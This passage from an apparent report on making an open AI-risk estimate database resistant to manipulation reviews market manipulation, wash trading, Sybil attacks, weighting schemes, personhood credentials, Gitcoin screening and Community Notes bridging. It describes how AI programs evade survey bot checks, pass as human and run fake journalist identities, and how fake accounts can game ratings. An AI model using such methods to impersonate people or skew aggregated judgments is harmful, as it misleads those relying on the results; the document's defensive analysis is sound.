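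The study also identifies 821 accounts as likely manipulators. They made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods and broke even in the others. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the accounts for their profits in the suspicious periods, and some of the roughly 243,000 traders would have profited then by luck.

A rule change in August 2026 provided a better test. Polymarket began settling the bet on the average bitcoin price over the final 60 seconds, so a push that lasts ten seconds moves the average only a sixth as much as it moves the price. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the late pushes that remained no longer changed the result more often than in normal periods. Bets on fifteen-minute periods had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule, when late trading in them increased by only about 7 percent.

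Operators who use incident counts as calibration questions could apply the same idea by counting over a longer period. If an incident database normally adds 20 cases of AI-assisted fraud a month, ten false reports raise a one-month count by half but a one-year count by only about 4 percent. With the longer period, however, contributors would wait longer for their scores.

Some events are even easier to change. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports a warning from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, about bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet a particular person or attend an event. The person the bet is about can decide the result, or a bettor can try to persuade them. A question about whether an AI company will publish a safety report has the same weakness, because the company's staff may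 be able to both forecast the answer and choose it.

Regulators and prosecutors also deal with a different offence, trading on secret information. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a soldier accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. If the accusation is true, the bets may have made the price more accurate. There may be good reasons to punish such trading, but it would not make a risk estimate less reliable in the way that manipulation can.

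### Fake activity and open rankings

Manipulators can also inflate a measure of popularity. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners so that a market looks busier than it is. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for it on Polymarket in three steps:

1. Give each account a score for how often it sells what it has bought.
2. Adjust the score towards the scores of the accounts it trades with, and repeat until the scores stop changing.
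3. Count trades between two high-scoring accounts as likely wash trades.

Automated traders also buy and sell often, but they trade with the general public. Wash traders trade mostly with one another.

By this method, nearly a quarter of all trading on Polymarket up to October 2025 was probably fake. The share peaked at almost 60 percent in December 2024, which made the site look about two and a half times as busy as it was. It fell below 5 percent by May 2025, then rose to about 20 percent in October. These figures are estimates, because nobody has a list of proven wash trades to check them against. But some groups of accounts traded almost entirely among themselves, and the largest had tens of thousands of members.

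Most of these traders were probably trying to earn free digital tokens, which many people expected Polymarket to give to active users, rather than to mislead anyone about an election. Trading carried no fees, and anyone could open many accounts. Whatever the motive, fake trades can also push a market up Polymarket's home page, which ranks markets by their trading over the past 24 hours. Polymarket stopped accounts from trading with themselves in April 2023, but the highest levels of wash trading came later, between separate accounts.

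An open risk database would have a similar problem if it ranked risks by the number of votes or views. Ranking by average rating helps, but not much for entries with few ratings. Suppose one risk has an average of 3.0 on a five-point scale and the risk above it has 3.2. The next table shows how many false ratings of 5 would move the lower risk ahead:

| Honest ratings of the lower risk | False ratings needed |
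|---|---|
| 34 | 4 |
| 163 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 112 |

The first two rows use the smallest and largest numbers of raters per risk in the MIT Delphi study.

As with peer scores, assigning entries to contributors at random would make manipulation harder. If every account rates 15 of 1,700 risks, only about one account in 113 will get any particular risk. A manipulator would then need about 450 accounts, instead of four, to place four false ratings on it. But specialists could no longer choose the risks they know best.

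False ratings could also be harder to detect than wash trades. Sirolly and colleagues could see which accounts traded with each other because every trade has two sides. A rating involves only one account, so it creates no similar record of links between accounts.

### Cases that nobody notices

Rhode and Strumpf conclude that manipulating a political market for more than a short time is difficult and expensive. But in Rasooly and Rozzi's randomised experiment on Manifold, more than half of the effect on prices remained after 60 days. Historical records probably overrepresent failed attempts, because people notice when a price falls 44 points and bounces back, while a lasting 5-point move looks like an ordinary change of opinion.

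The records also lack an identical market that nobody tried to manipulate. Betfair is a useful comparison for Intrade, as are the fifteen-minute bets for the bitcoin case, but both differed from the suspected markets in other ways. The New York study has only the odds from before and after each accusation.

Missing cases can't explain the whole disagreement. Rhode and Strumpf made trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets themselves, in random directions and for a known purpose, and the effect still halved within two hours and disappeared within twelve. A presidential election attracts many traders who follow the same polls and know when the market will settle, while the Manifold markets were much smaller and covered a wide range of subjects.

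Both kinds of evidence show that one person can move a price at first, and that active markets are harder to distort. On Polymarket, the effect of a $1 million purchase on the price shrank to about a fiftieth of its earlier size as trading grew. Where few people contribute to a risk database, its operators should not count on other contributors to correct a false estimate quickly.

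## Stopping one person from counting as many

Several of the protections described so far limit what each account can do. The median resists fake estimates until they outnumber the honest ones, random assignment keeps a small group from concentrating on one entry, and a betting limit restrains a rich trader who has only one account. A Sybil attack, in which one person or group controls many accounts, can defeat all three.

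### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) gave that name to one party posing as several members of a network. In the paper's model, members know one another only through the messages they send. Douceur proved that without a central authority to certify identities, they can prevent the attack only under conditions that no large network meets.

Without an authority, members can test newcomers directly by giving each account a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a computing puzzle within a minute. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old laptop, so someone with 500 times that laptop's computing power can pass as 500 people. If the network tests accounts at different times, an attacker can use the same machine to pass the test for any number of accounts.

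Members can instead let accepted accounts vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs five vouches, an attacker with five accepted accounts can admit any number of others. Even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can get many identities accepted if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each of 200 groups of five and collect enough vouches for all 200.

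To prevent one person from counting as many, everyone would need nearly equal resources, all members would have to test all newcomers simultaneously, and the number of vouches required would have to exceed the number of hostile members. An open website cannot meet these conditions. It can instead check official documents or meet people in person, but then contributors must trust whoever does the checking. The theorem also does not establish how many resources each extra account takes or how much influence it brings.

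### What extra accounts gain

Suppose a database has 100 honest contributors and one manipulator, each with the same accuracy score and a stake of 100 units. The manipulator then opens 24 more accounts, gives the same test answers from all 25, and splits the stake evenly among them.

| How the operators set weights | Manipulator's share with one account | Share with 25 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1.0% | 20% |
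| Performance weighting | 1.0% | 20% |
| Square root of stake | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| In proportion to stake | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Performance weighting does not stop one person from counting as many, because each copy of a high-scoring account gets the same score and therefore the same weight. If the database shows answers before a question closes, that person can also copy another contributor's answers.

A person with no skill can also use many accounts to manufacture a good record. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so someone who submits a different set from each of 1,024 accounts is certain to get one perfect record and can abandon the other accounts. With 20 questions, guaranteeing a perfect record would take more than a million accounts. But a manipulator may not need a perfect record, and random guessing gets at least 15 of 20 questions right about once in 48 tries.

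Square-root weighting is meant to limit the influence of wealthy contributors. A stake of 100 units in one account has a weight of √100 = 10. The same stake split over 25 accounts of 4 units each has a weight of 25 × √4 = 50. In general, splitting a stake equally over n accounts multiplies its weight by √n.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concave is the New Linear* that charging a fee for each account reduces this gain but does not restore the limit on the influence of wealth. If the fee is c, an account with a stake of w costs w + c in total and provides a weight of √w. A contributor gets the most weight per unit spent, 1/(2√c), by setting w equal to c. With a fee of 1 unit, a budget of 100 buys 50 accounts and a weight of 50. With a fee of 4, it buys a weight of about 25. In both cases, doubling the budget doubles the weight. Bennett and colleagues also prove that minimum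 balances do not solve the problem.

They also recalculated 50 past votes at five organisations that govern themselves through digital tokens, as if square-root voting had applied. Splitting the tokens would have multiplied an attacker's voting power by 1,172 to 4,039. At Uniswap, one of the five, an attacker could have won a vote worth $300 million for about $75,000.

Some public funding programmes use square roots too. In quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, with a subsidy making up the difference. A single $100 donation attracts no subsidy, but if the donor splits it between two accounts, the project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200, including a $100 subsidy, as *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows.

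Two real people can use a similar trick without fake accounts, so an identity check would not stop them. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes two voters who each support a different project under square-root voting. If each voter spends 100 units on their own project, each project gets 10 votes. If each voter instead splits the 100 units evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50 ≈ 14.1 votes.

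### How convincing false participants have become

Websites have long used puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated programs. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that by 2010 paid workers were solving 1,000 of them for as little as a dollar. Programs can now pass every challenge in one widely used version, with no more attempts than a person needs. In another experiment Porcelli cites, judges talked to both a person and an AI model playing a humanlike character, and they picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time.

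Online surveys face the same threat. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI program that answers survey questions coherently and evades checks for careless or automated respondents. According to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*, Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer trust that survey responses come from real people.

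Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that contamination of surveys is real and substantial, but that Westwood overstates the threat from AI and conflates distinct risks. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Their objection is still reasonable, because showing that a program can pass the checks does not show how many respondents are programs. But the possibility alone is a problem for an open database, because its operators could no longer treat a coherent explanation as evidence of a separate person.

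False experts can also go undetected for a long time. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to help run seven fake journalist identities. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names. The first known article appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, so the campaign got past human editors for more than a year. Its mass-produced social media comments attracted little attention, which suggests that a few well-developed identities can achieve more than many crude ones.

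The same OpenAI investigation found a Russian campaign with a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees were real people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. They would have passed any check that each contributor was a real person with only one account.

A manipulator can also contribute under real experts' names if a risk database checks only that those experts exist. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that the company had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community". Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website listed at least one author without her knowledge, as well as experts who had died before the institute existed.

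### Making accounts more expensive

Operators can make each account cost money or time. X, the social media site, requires people who rate its fact-checking notes to verify a phone number, which Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimate costs a manipulator about $3 per account per month. The table compares this with other barriers:

| Barrier | Cost of 1,000 accounts | Honest people it deters | What it reveals |
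|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | About $1 | People who find the puzzles hard | Very little |
| Phone number | About $3,000 a month | People who will not share a number | The number |
| $20 deposit, returned after a year | About $800 in interest, at 4 percent | People who cannot spare the money | Usually, payment details |
| Six-month waiting period | Six months, however many accounts | People with urgent information | Nothing |

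A company that wants to change an important risk estimate could afford any of these. The third barrier could cost it up to $20,000 if the operators keep the deposits of fake accounts. To do that, they would have to identify the fakes, and they would sometimes take an honest person's money by mistake.

Waiting periods are weak because all of one person's accounts can wait at the same time. *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (2026) instead uses continued participation as the barrier. If each account had to submit a few careful estimates every month, a manipulator with many accounts would have a lot of work to do by hand, but an AI program could do most of it. The manipulator can also have the accounts behave well for months before using them to push one estimate.

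Limiting the weight of each new account only raises the number of accounts a manipulator needs. If new accounts count for a tenth as much as old ones, the manipulator needs ten times as many. Limiting the combined weight of all new accounts is a stronger protection. If they share 10 percent of the total, no number of them can move an arithmetic mean of probabilities by more than 10 percentage points. But honest newcomers share the same 10 percent. If 950 of 1,000 new accounts are fake, the 50 honest ones together have only 0.5 percent of the total weight.

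### Vouching and trust graphs

Douceur objects to vouching because fake accounts can vouch for one another. SybilGuard, a method based on social networks, relies on the difficulty of persuading honest people to vouch for fake accounts. These accounts may have thousands of links to one another, but they should have only a few to honest accounts.

SybilGuard follows a random chain of links from each account. A trusted account accepts a newcomer if their chains cross. Chains that start at fake accounts rarely reach the honest part of the network, so the number of fakes accepted depends mainly on how many honest people the attacker has fooled. Later methods, such as SybilLimit, lowered the limit on how many fakes can enter through each false friendship.

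A 2010 paper, *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, found that these methods all work by identifying the close-knit community around a trusted account. Honest people in a separate community can therefore look like fakes, and attackers can evade detection more easily by choosing their links carefully. AI risk experts in different countries or professions may have few links to one another, so these methods could exclude some of them.

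EigenTrust, another method, gives every account a trust score. Each account divides its trust among the accounts it vouches for, and some trust goes directly to accounts that the operators already trust:

tⱼ = a × pⱼ + (1 − a) × (c₁ⱼt₁ + … + cₙⱼtₙ)

Here tⱼ is account j's score, pⱼ is its share of the operators' direct trust, cᵢⱼ is the share of account i's vouches that go to account j, and a is the proportion of trust that comes directly from the operators. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

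Suppose a is 20 percent, and honest accounts mistakenly give 1 percent of their vouches to a group of fakes that vouch only for one another. The group gets 3.8 percent of all trust, whether it has five accounts or 5,000. Raising a to 50 percent would reduce the group's share to 1 percent but would also concentrate trust around the people the operators chose.

Duniter, a system for creating digital currencies, uses vouching. It pays each member a basic income, so a person with fake accounts would collect more than one. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes Duniter's defense, which combines members' certifications of one another with time limits and rules about the network's shape. Other currencies rely on physical gatherings where each person receives one token.

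Vouching costs little money but reveals who knows whom. An employee of an AI company who wants to contribute secretly might have to ask colleagues to vouch for the account, which would tell them whose it is.

### Verified identity and personhood credentials

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* identifies trusted certification as the only approach with the potential to eliminate Sybil attacks. But somebody has to make sure, usually by hand or in person, that each person gets only one certificate, and has to cancel lost or stolen certificates. This is expensive for a volunteer project.

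Identity checks also create a record that could leak. Porcelli reports that one company serves over 60 percent of the websites that check visitors' ages in US states that require it. The company often collects face photos, government IDs and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

Personhood credentials are meant to avoid such records. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set out two requirements:

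- An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential.
- The credential produces a different pseudonym for each website. Neither the websites nor the issuer can connect a person's pseudonyms, even if they cooperate.

The holder of a credential uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the holder tries to open a second account at the database, the credential produces the same pseudonym, so the database can refuse the account. The database can also ban a pseudonym without knowing whose it is.

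Porcelli proposes a version based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents:

1. The person's wallet shows an official identity record to an issuer.
2. The issuer signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them, much as someone might sign the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper.
3. The person spends a token at a website.
4. The website checks the signature and learns only that a trusted issuer accepted the person.

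The limit on tokens per person will hold only once wallets prevent someone from registering with the issuer under several pseudonyms. Even then, each token is valid for a limited period and websites cannot link one token to another, so a person could open a new account in a risk database each period. A lasting pseudonym, as Adler and colleagues describe, would prevent this and let the contributor build a track record. Porcelli also prefers pseudonyms, but ones that last only one period, and says the necessary technology is not ready for use.

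Any system that checks that each contributor is a different person would exclude some people at first. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. World, a company that scans people's irises instead, says it has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2 percent of the world's population.

People can also rent out their credentials. Idena, an early system, required its members to pass tests at the same moment, in line with Douceur's theorem, but Porcelli notes that some members then rented their accounts to others. A manipulator who pays 100 people with valid credentials to submit a chosen number gets one opinion counted 100 times.

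### Protecting insiders

Anonymity matters most for contributors inside AI companies, who may have seen alarming test results and could lose their jobs for revealing them. A verified name would make such a contributor more credible, but a leak or a court order could expose them. Adler and colleagues warn that some people may stay silent even when a credential protects them, for fear that someone will link it to their identity.

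An unlinkable credential removes the most dangerous record but leaves other clues. The website can still see the visitor's network address unless they use Tor, a network that hides it. The contribution itself may reveal more. Suppose only five of a company's 2,000 employees saw a certain safety test result. Anyone who mentions that result is anonymous only among those five.

A track record makes insiders easier to identify, because each estimate adds a clue to their job and knowledge. They can reduce this risk by opening a new account for a sensitive estimate, but then they lose the weight they have earned, and the operators may treat the account as a possible fake.

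A personhood credential also does not show that its holder is an insider. A company could issue credentials that prove employment without revealing a name, but few companies would want to help employees publish alarming estimates. The database could instead let one trusted editor check a contributor's employment and keep the name secret. The database could then give the estimate more weight, but the contributor would have to trust that editor completely.

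### Screening in public funding rounds

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has published unusually detailed results from screening for fake accounts. It used quadratic funding, so donors had a strong reason to split their donations across several accounts. A donation from an unverified account had 50 percent of the normal effect on subsidies, and one from a fully verified account had up to 150 percent, so three unverified accounts could match one fully verified account.

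Gitcoin combined human reviewers, fixed rules and a machine-learning model to flag suspicious accounts. To estimate how many were really fake, people judged random samples. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives the results for four rounds:

| Round | Accounts flagged | Share flagged | Estimated share that were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 853 | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| 12 | 8,100 | 27.9% | 16.4% |
| 13 | 2,071 | About 12% | 14.1% |
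| 14 | 16,073 | 35.8% | 22.1% |

In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of 44,886 contributors but estimated that only about 9,900 were fake. By that estimate, even if it caught every fake, it wrongly flagged more than 6,000 people, about 18 percent of the honest contributors. Gitcoin says the screening kept $879,000 in subsidies from going to the wrong projects. Many of the fake accounts belonged to people hoping for free digital tokens, which was also a motive for the wash trading on Polymarket.

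Gitcoin partly blames the errors on a cut in human reviews, from 12,000 in round 13 to 3,000 in round 14. The cut saved about $14,000, which seems too little to justify thousands of honest people losing their influence over the result. The true error rate is uncertain, though, because the human reviewers could also be wrong.

Identity checks did not replace this screening. Gitcoin's *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* reports that 58 percent of the accounts removed in the next round had a Gitcoin Passport, a collection of proofs such as links to other online accounts. Many honest users had one too, so that figure alone does not show whether the passport helped. But the analysis also found little relationship between the strength of an account's proofs and whether Gitcoin's algorithms flagged it.

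Defenders of screening at the platform argue that strict checks can exclude more honest people than fake ones. In their example, 20 of 100 accounts are fake. Strict checks count only 20 accounts fully and another 20 partially. Screening instead removes 15 accounts, two of them honest, which leaves seven fakes among the remaining 85. The numbers are invented, but a risk database would face the same choice.

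Gitcoin later added a discount for donors who behave alike. If ten people give $1 each, plain quadratic funding gives their project $100. If the discount treated them as one person giving $10, the project would get only $10. Miller, Weyl and Kanich, who designed the discount, report in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) that Gitcoin used it in 89 percent of its rounds over about a year and a half, and distributed just over $4 million.

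In 2025, 9,991 donors gave $95,278 to 235 projects in a round with $600,000 in subsidies, according to Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results*. One participant compared two projects:

| Project | Donors | Donations | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Ninja | 41 | $79.68 | $5,298 |
| SuperUI | 79 | $250.45 | $356 |

Plain quadratic funding would have given SuperUI about six times ABI Ninja's subsidy if each project's donors had all given the same amount. With the discount and screening, SuperUI got a fifteenth of ABI Ninja's subsidy. Gitcoin said such gaps arise because the method favours projects whose donors also support other projects. Another project, which ranked fifth by number of donors but 22nd by subsidy, said it had brought in many people new to Gitcoin. The published figures don't show whether the discount stopped a bloc or penalised a real community.

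A risk database could mistake specialists for a bloc if they all rate one entry and ignore the rest. Colleagues who have seen the same test result would also look like a bloc.

The 2025 round also used a machine-learning model from Human Passport (2025). Gitcoin says the model sometimes wrongly flags new users with little history, which would describe most visitors to an open database. The model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check its errors. One project asked Gitcoin to publish how many of each project's donors the model had removed.

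### Agreement across opposing groups

Bridging methods give credit for agreement between people who usually disagree. The best known is behind Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core algorithm models each rating as:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

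Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is the note's score. The rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the note's slant fₙ are positions on a scale that the algorithm works out from past ratings and that usually matches political orientation. X publishes a note only if iₙ is above about 0.40.

With the raters' positions fixed, the calculation amounts to drawing a straight line through the ratings and reading its height at the middle of the scale. Suppose 90 raters at 0.5 call a note helpful and ten at −0.5 call it unhelpful. The line runs from 1 down to 0, so its height in the middle is 0.5, although 90 percent of raters liked the note. If μ and iᵤ together account for 0.2, the note scores 0.3 and stays hidden. If the average rating were 0.9 on both sides, it would score 0.7. (The real calculation also pulls all the estimates towards zero, which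 matters most when there are few ratings.)

Fake accounts that all take one side therefore gain much less than they would in a simple vote. But bridging needs a lot of data. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes unpublished. With as few ratings per note as on X, it left more than 40 percent unpublished, even when all raters were honest.

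Bad raters did much more damage. When about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating, the algorithm published only unhelpful ones. It has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final results, but this many bad raters changed the results enough to escape it.

Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, studied an attack in which a manipulator gives some accounts a left-leaning history of ratings and others a right-leaning one, then has all of them support the same note. In a simulation, 100 accounts that had each rated 100 notes covered most of the range of viewpoints. Using X's data, they calculated that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-average scores over the publication threshold, though notes with very low scores were safe.

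The estimated cost of ten accounts and ten ratings is $30.50. At the same rate of 5 cents per rating, giving each account a history of 100 ratings would add $50, for a total of about $80. These figures cover only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards that look for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings.

X has also added a defence based on this research. It asks a sample of users to rate each note, calculates a second score from their ratings alone, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. If X asks 1 percent of users, a manipulator needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that researchers still lack a formal account of what bridging guarantees, so they have to test its properties case by case.

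A risk database could use bridging to choose which explanations to display beside an estimate. Using it to weight the estimates is harder to justify, because two opposing groups can agree and both be wrong. It can also make the smaller group a target for fake accounts. Suppose a group of 90 worried contributors and a group of ten sceptics each receive half the total weight. If ten fake sceptics joined, they would hold a quarter of the weight, compared with 9 percent under equal weighting.

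### Disclosed automated contributors

If an AI program contributes openly instead of posing as a person, the operators can label its estimates, test it on many questions and publish its results separately. They still have to decide how many contributors it counts as.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that anyone can copy an AI agent at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. Personhood credentials cannot solve this directly, because a program has no body or official identity. Some operators will also run the same AI model under different names. Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests suggest that, together, such programs would be worth little more than one independent contributor.

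Adler and colleagues suggest linking each program to its owner's credential. The database could then detect when several programs have the same owner, without learning who the owner is, and suspend the owner's right to run programs if one misbehaves. This would also expose programs that claim to represent users who do not exist. Porcelli proposes counting each program toward its owner's allowance, so an owner who runs 50 programs gets no more accounts than anyone else.

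If a disclosed program gets no weight and a hidden one counts as a full contributor, owners will have a reason to hide their programs. A better rule would let disclosed programs earn weight through calibration questions but limit the combined weight of all programs that share an owner or an AI model. Owners could still misreport which model they use, so the database's operators would have to check by comparing the programs' errors on settled questions.
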